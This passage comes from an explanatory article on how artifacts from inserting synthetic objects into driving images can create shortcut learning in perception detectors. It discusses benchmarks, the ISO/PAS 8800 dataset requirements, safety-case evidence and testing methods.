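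Luo and colleagues ran seven existing planners on each original and edited scene, keeping the other inputs the same. In 78% to 92% of the edited scenes, the planned path entered the hazard area. They describe no training on the edited scenes, so the failures are hard to attribute to a shortcut learned from this editor. Some of the failures could be the opposite error, in which a planner doesn't recognise a hazard because it looks wrong. *ReactBench-AD* checked for this error with an ordinary detector. *ExceptionDrive* relies on the reviews, which show that the hazards are plausible to people and to a language model, but not necessarily to a planner.

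The main paper also reports no control test with editing artifacts but no hazard, so a planner that changes its path may be responding to the hazard or to the artifacts.

The collection includes another 9,259 edited pairs that the benchmark doesn't use, which Luo and colleagues offer for failure analysis and future expansion. The same editor made both sets, so training a planner on the extra pairs and then testing it on the benchmark would create the situation described at the start of this section. If the planner scored well, its developer would need to confirm the result on real hazards.

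Finally, testers can use a detector to score the images. He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Evaluation of Synthetic Images for Camera Object Detection Model*, reconstructed scenes from the Waymo dataset with Gaussian splatting. They rated static scenes rendered from new viewpoints and dynamic scenes in which a simulator had added moving objects. They found that the static scenes already had high quality, but the objects in the dynamic scenes needed further work. They also warn against judging such images by visual quality alone, because a simulation must be credible enough for its purpose.

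A detector's score fits that purpose better than a general measure of image quality, but it depends on the detector. If the detector was trained only on real images, a low score identifies objects that don't match what it learned, but a high score doesn't rule out artifacts that have no effect on its output. If it was trained on objects from the same software, the artifacts may themselves raise the score, which would make the test circular.

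### What the road-vehicle standards cover

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a defined use. The most specific guidance for AI in road vehicles is the International Organization for Standardization's 2024 specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It extends two older standards: ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions such as a failing chip or a software bug, and ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies, where everything works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. A detector that misses wheelchair users because it learned to look for seams has a functional insufficiency, since nothing in it is broken.

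The contents list and introduction of ISO/PAS 8800 don't mention insertion artifacts. The closest topics are the dataset life cycle, virtual versus physical testing, and confidence in software tools, which each have their own clause or subclause. ISO explains that AI applications vary too much for detailed requirements, so the specification focuses on principles for building each project's safety argument. A developer who inserts objects therefore has to identify the risk from artifacts and address it in that argument.

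*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Qualcomm, which makes chips for vehicles, describes how the specification treats datasets. It lists nine properties that developers should turn into requirements, among them completeness, representativeness, traceability and independence. Completeness means that the data cover the situations in which the vehicle will drive. Independence means that information doesn't leak between datasets through shared sources or collection methods. The paper's examples of such leaks are neighbouring video frames that end up in both the training and the test data, and datasets that come entirely from the same streets.

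Inserting objects can make test data look more complete, but it may also make the test data less independent of the training data. For example, a requirement for 1,000 wheelchair users in the test data is easy to meet by inserting 900 of them. If the training data came from the same software, the two datasets share a collection method. It is reasonable to treat this as a breach of independence, although the paper's examples don't include it.

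Matching test data to training data is often good practice, but it can hide shortcut learning. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend compressing training, validation and test data in the same way to avoid a shift between them. If a developer applied the same rule to object insertion, all three datasets would contain the same kinds of artifacts, and the detector would not process images without them until it was used on the road.

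ISO/PAS 8800 appeared in December 2024, and ISO has listed it as "to be revised" since 10 February 2026. A project by DIN, the German standards body, called *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, began on 2 June 2026 and is to produce a technical report. A worked example with inserted objects would fit well in that report. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, and the UN and EU rules on automated driving are separate documents, so the findings about ISO/PAS 8800 don't carry over to them.

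### An argument from a driverless train

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) gives an example of how a safety case can deal with synthetic data. The system is a driverless regional train, and the component is a network that marks the track in camera images. The argument has two requirements. The difference in performance between real and synthetic images must stay below a threshold:

|performance on real images − performance on synthetic images| ≤ ε

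The network's internal activity must also be similar on real and synthetic images, which the developer checks by comparing activation distributions in chosen layers. This requirement exists because performance comparisons depend heavily on which images the testers happen to use.

The wheelchair detector from the mixed test set would fail the performance requirement at any sensible threshold, since its recall differs by 28 points between real and inserted users. A detector with a smaller gap could still rely on a shortcut. Suppose the inserted users are further away than the real ones, so that a detector without a shortcut would find 60% of them and 70% of the real users. If artifacts raise that 60% to 70%, the gap disappears. To reduce this risk, *Landscape of AI safety concerns* calls for datasets that are alike in other respects, such as weather and the objects present. Matched pairs meet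 this condition almost perfectly.

The requirement on internal activity is harder to interpret. A strict threshold would have rejected the simulated deer in the camera-trap study, although they improved accuracy on real deer. A match between the distributions also holds only for the layers and the measure that the testers chose. The paper leaves the thresholds to a team of AI, safety and railway experts and doesn't claim that its example metrics are sufficient.

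### A certified simulator and realistic images

Certifying a simulator does not establish that its images are realistic. In a press release of 28 May, aiMotive (2026) describes a joint project with the perception company STRADVISION that used Gaussian splatting to turn recordings from Korean roads into 3D scenes. aiMotive claims that the resulting synthetic sensor data are "indistinguishable from the original footage". It also states that its simulator is certified under ISO 26262 at ASIL D, the standard's strictest integrity level.

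The certificate concerns the simulator as a software tool, particularly the risk that a fault in it introduces or hides an error in the vehicle. A simulator can meet its specification and still render every pedestrian with too little noise. ISO/PAS 8800 covers confidence in software tools and the comparison of virtual with physical testing in separate clauses. According to ISO, the document also gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods, which would include the image generators many developers use to insert objects.

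The claim about the images needs measurements to support it, and the release contains none. A panel of human viewers wouldn't be enough, because people miss traces that a network can detect. The claim also compares synthetic data with the original footage, but aiMotive says users can add vehicles and pedestrians that weren't in the recording, and these have no original to compare with. In their own scenes, He and colleagues found that the reconstructed streets did better than the added objects when tested with a detector.

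### Evidence for a safety case

An artifact shortcut can cause a collision only if the training data makes artifacts a useful cue and the tests fail to reveal that the detector uses them. A safety case should therefore contain evidence about both the training data and the tests. The table shows what a developer could report for the wheelchair detector, using the invented numbers from earlier sections.

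| Evidence | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Inserted share of each class in training | Wheelchair users 0.9, other pedestrians 0.01 |
| Background artifact rate in training | 0.001 |
| Insertion processes | Training: pasted web photographs with varied blending. Test: real objects only |
| Recall on real objects, with interval | 140 of 200 found, 70% (63% to 76%) |
| Change after re-inserting the same objects | +22 points (16 to 28), against +3 points for a control detector |
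| False detections in artifact-only edits | 12 in 200 edited regions, against 1 in the same regions before editing |

These entries would count against the detector because it misses too many real people and finds many of them once their images contain artifacts. Wheelchair users would make up only a small part of an average over all pedestrians, so that average could hide both problems. The developer should therefore report every entry by class.

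The bound for 300 objects also applies to the last two rows. If 300 independent artifact-only edits cause no false detections, the false detection rate for such edits is below 1% at 95% confidence. Likewise, if re-insertion turns no miss into a detection in 300 pairs, it does so for fewer than 1% of objects. The second result is weak evidence if the detector already finds all 300 people in the original photographs, because there are no misses to convert. In that case, testers should compare the detector's confidence scores or use pairs in which the people are distant or partly hidden.

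To produce this evidence, the developer needs to record each inserted object's source photograph or 3D model, mask, generator version, blending and any later processing, and to keep the unedited image. Without these records, nobody can calculate the inserted share or reproduce the artifacts for a control. This is a practical reason for the traceability that Abbaspour and colleagues list among the dataset properties. A new version of the image generator may leave different traces, so a detector retrained on its output needs to be tested with new artifact-only edits.

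The developer should fix the thresholds before testing and apply them to the unfavourable end of each confidence interval. Suppose the requirement is 95% recall and the detector finds 192 of 200 real people. Measured recall would be 96%, but the interval would extend down to about 92%, so the detector would not meet the requirement. The developer would then need to add more real people to the test set, improve the detector or narrow the claim, for example to daytime only.

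### Artifacts as triggers

A detector that treats an artifact as evidence for an object might also respond when something similar appears on a real street, whether by accident or because someone put it there. The classifier that relied on the source tag in horse photographs behaved this way. None of the driving experiments described so far tested whether an insertion artifact on a real street causes a false detection or suppresses a correct one, so they give no rate for either.

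Only some artifacts could act as triggers in the physical world. A camera adds its own noise to everything it records, so a printed picture can't easily reproduce the missing noise of an inpainted region. Sharp outlines, flat colours and light from the wrong direction remain visible on camera, and posters and vehicle wraps already have them.

Artifacts could also contribute to a more serious error, which is missing a person. An artifact multiplies the odds for a class by p/r, so it lowers them when artifacts are more common in the background (r) than among that class's objects (p). Suppose a developer protects the detector for wheelchair users by adding enough artifact-only edits to raise r to 0.1. If the inserted share of other pedestrians is 0.01, their factor is 0.01/0.1, or 0.1. A real pedestrian wearing something that resembles an artifact, such as a jacket with a sharp-edged reflective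 panel, would then have a tenth of the original odds of being detected. Testers can look for this effect by re-inserting real pedestrians and counting the detections that disappear.
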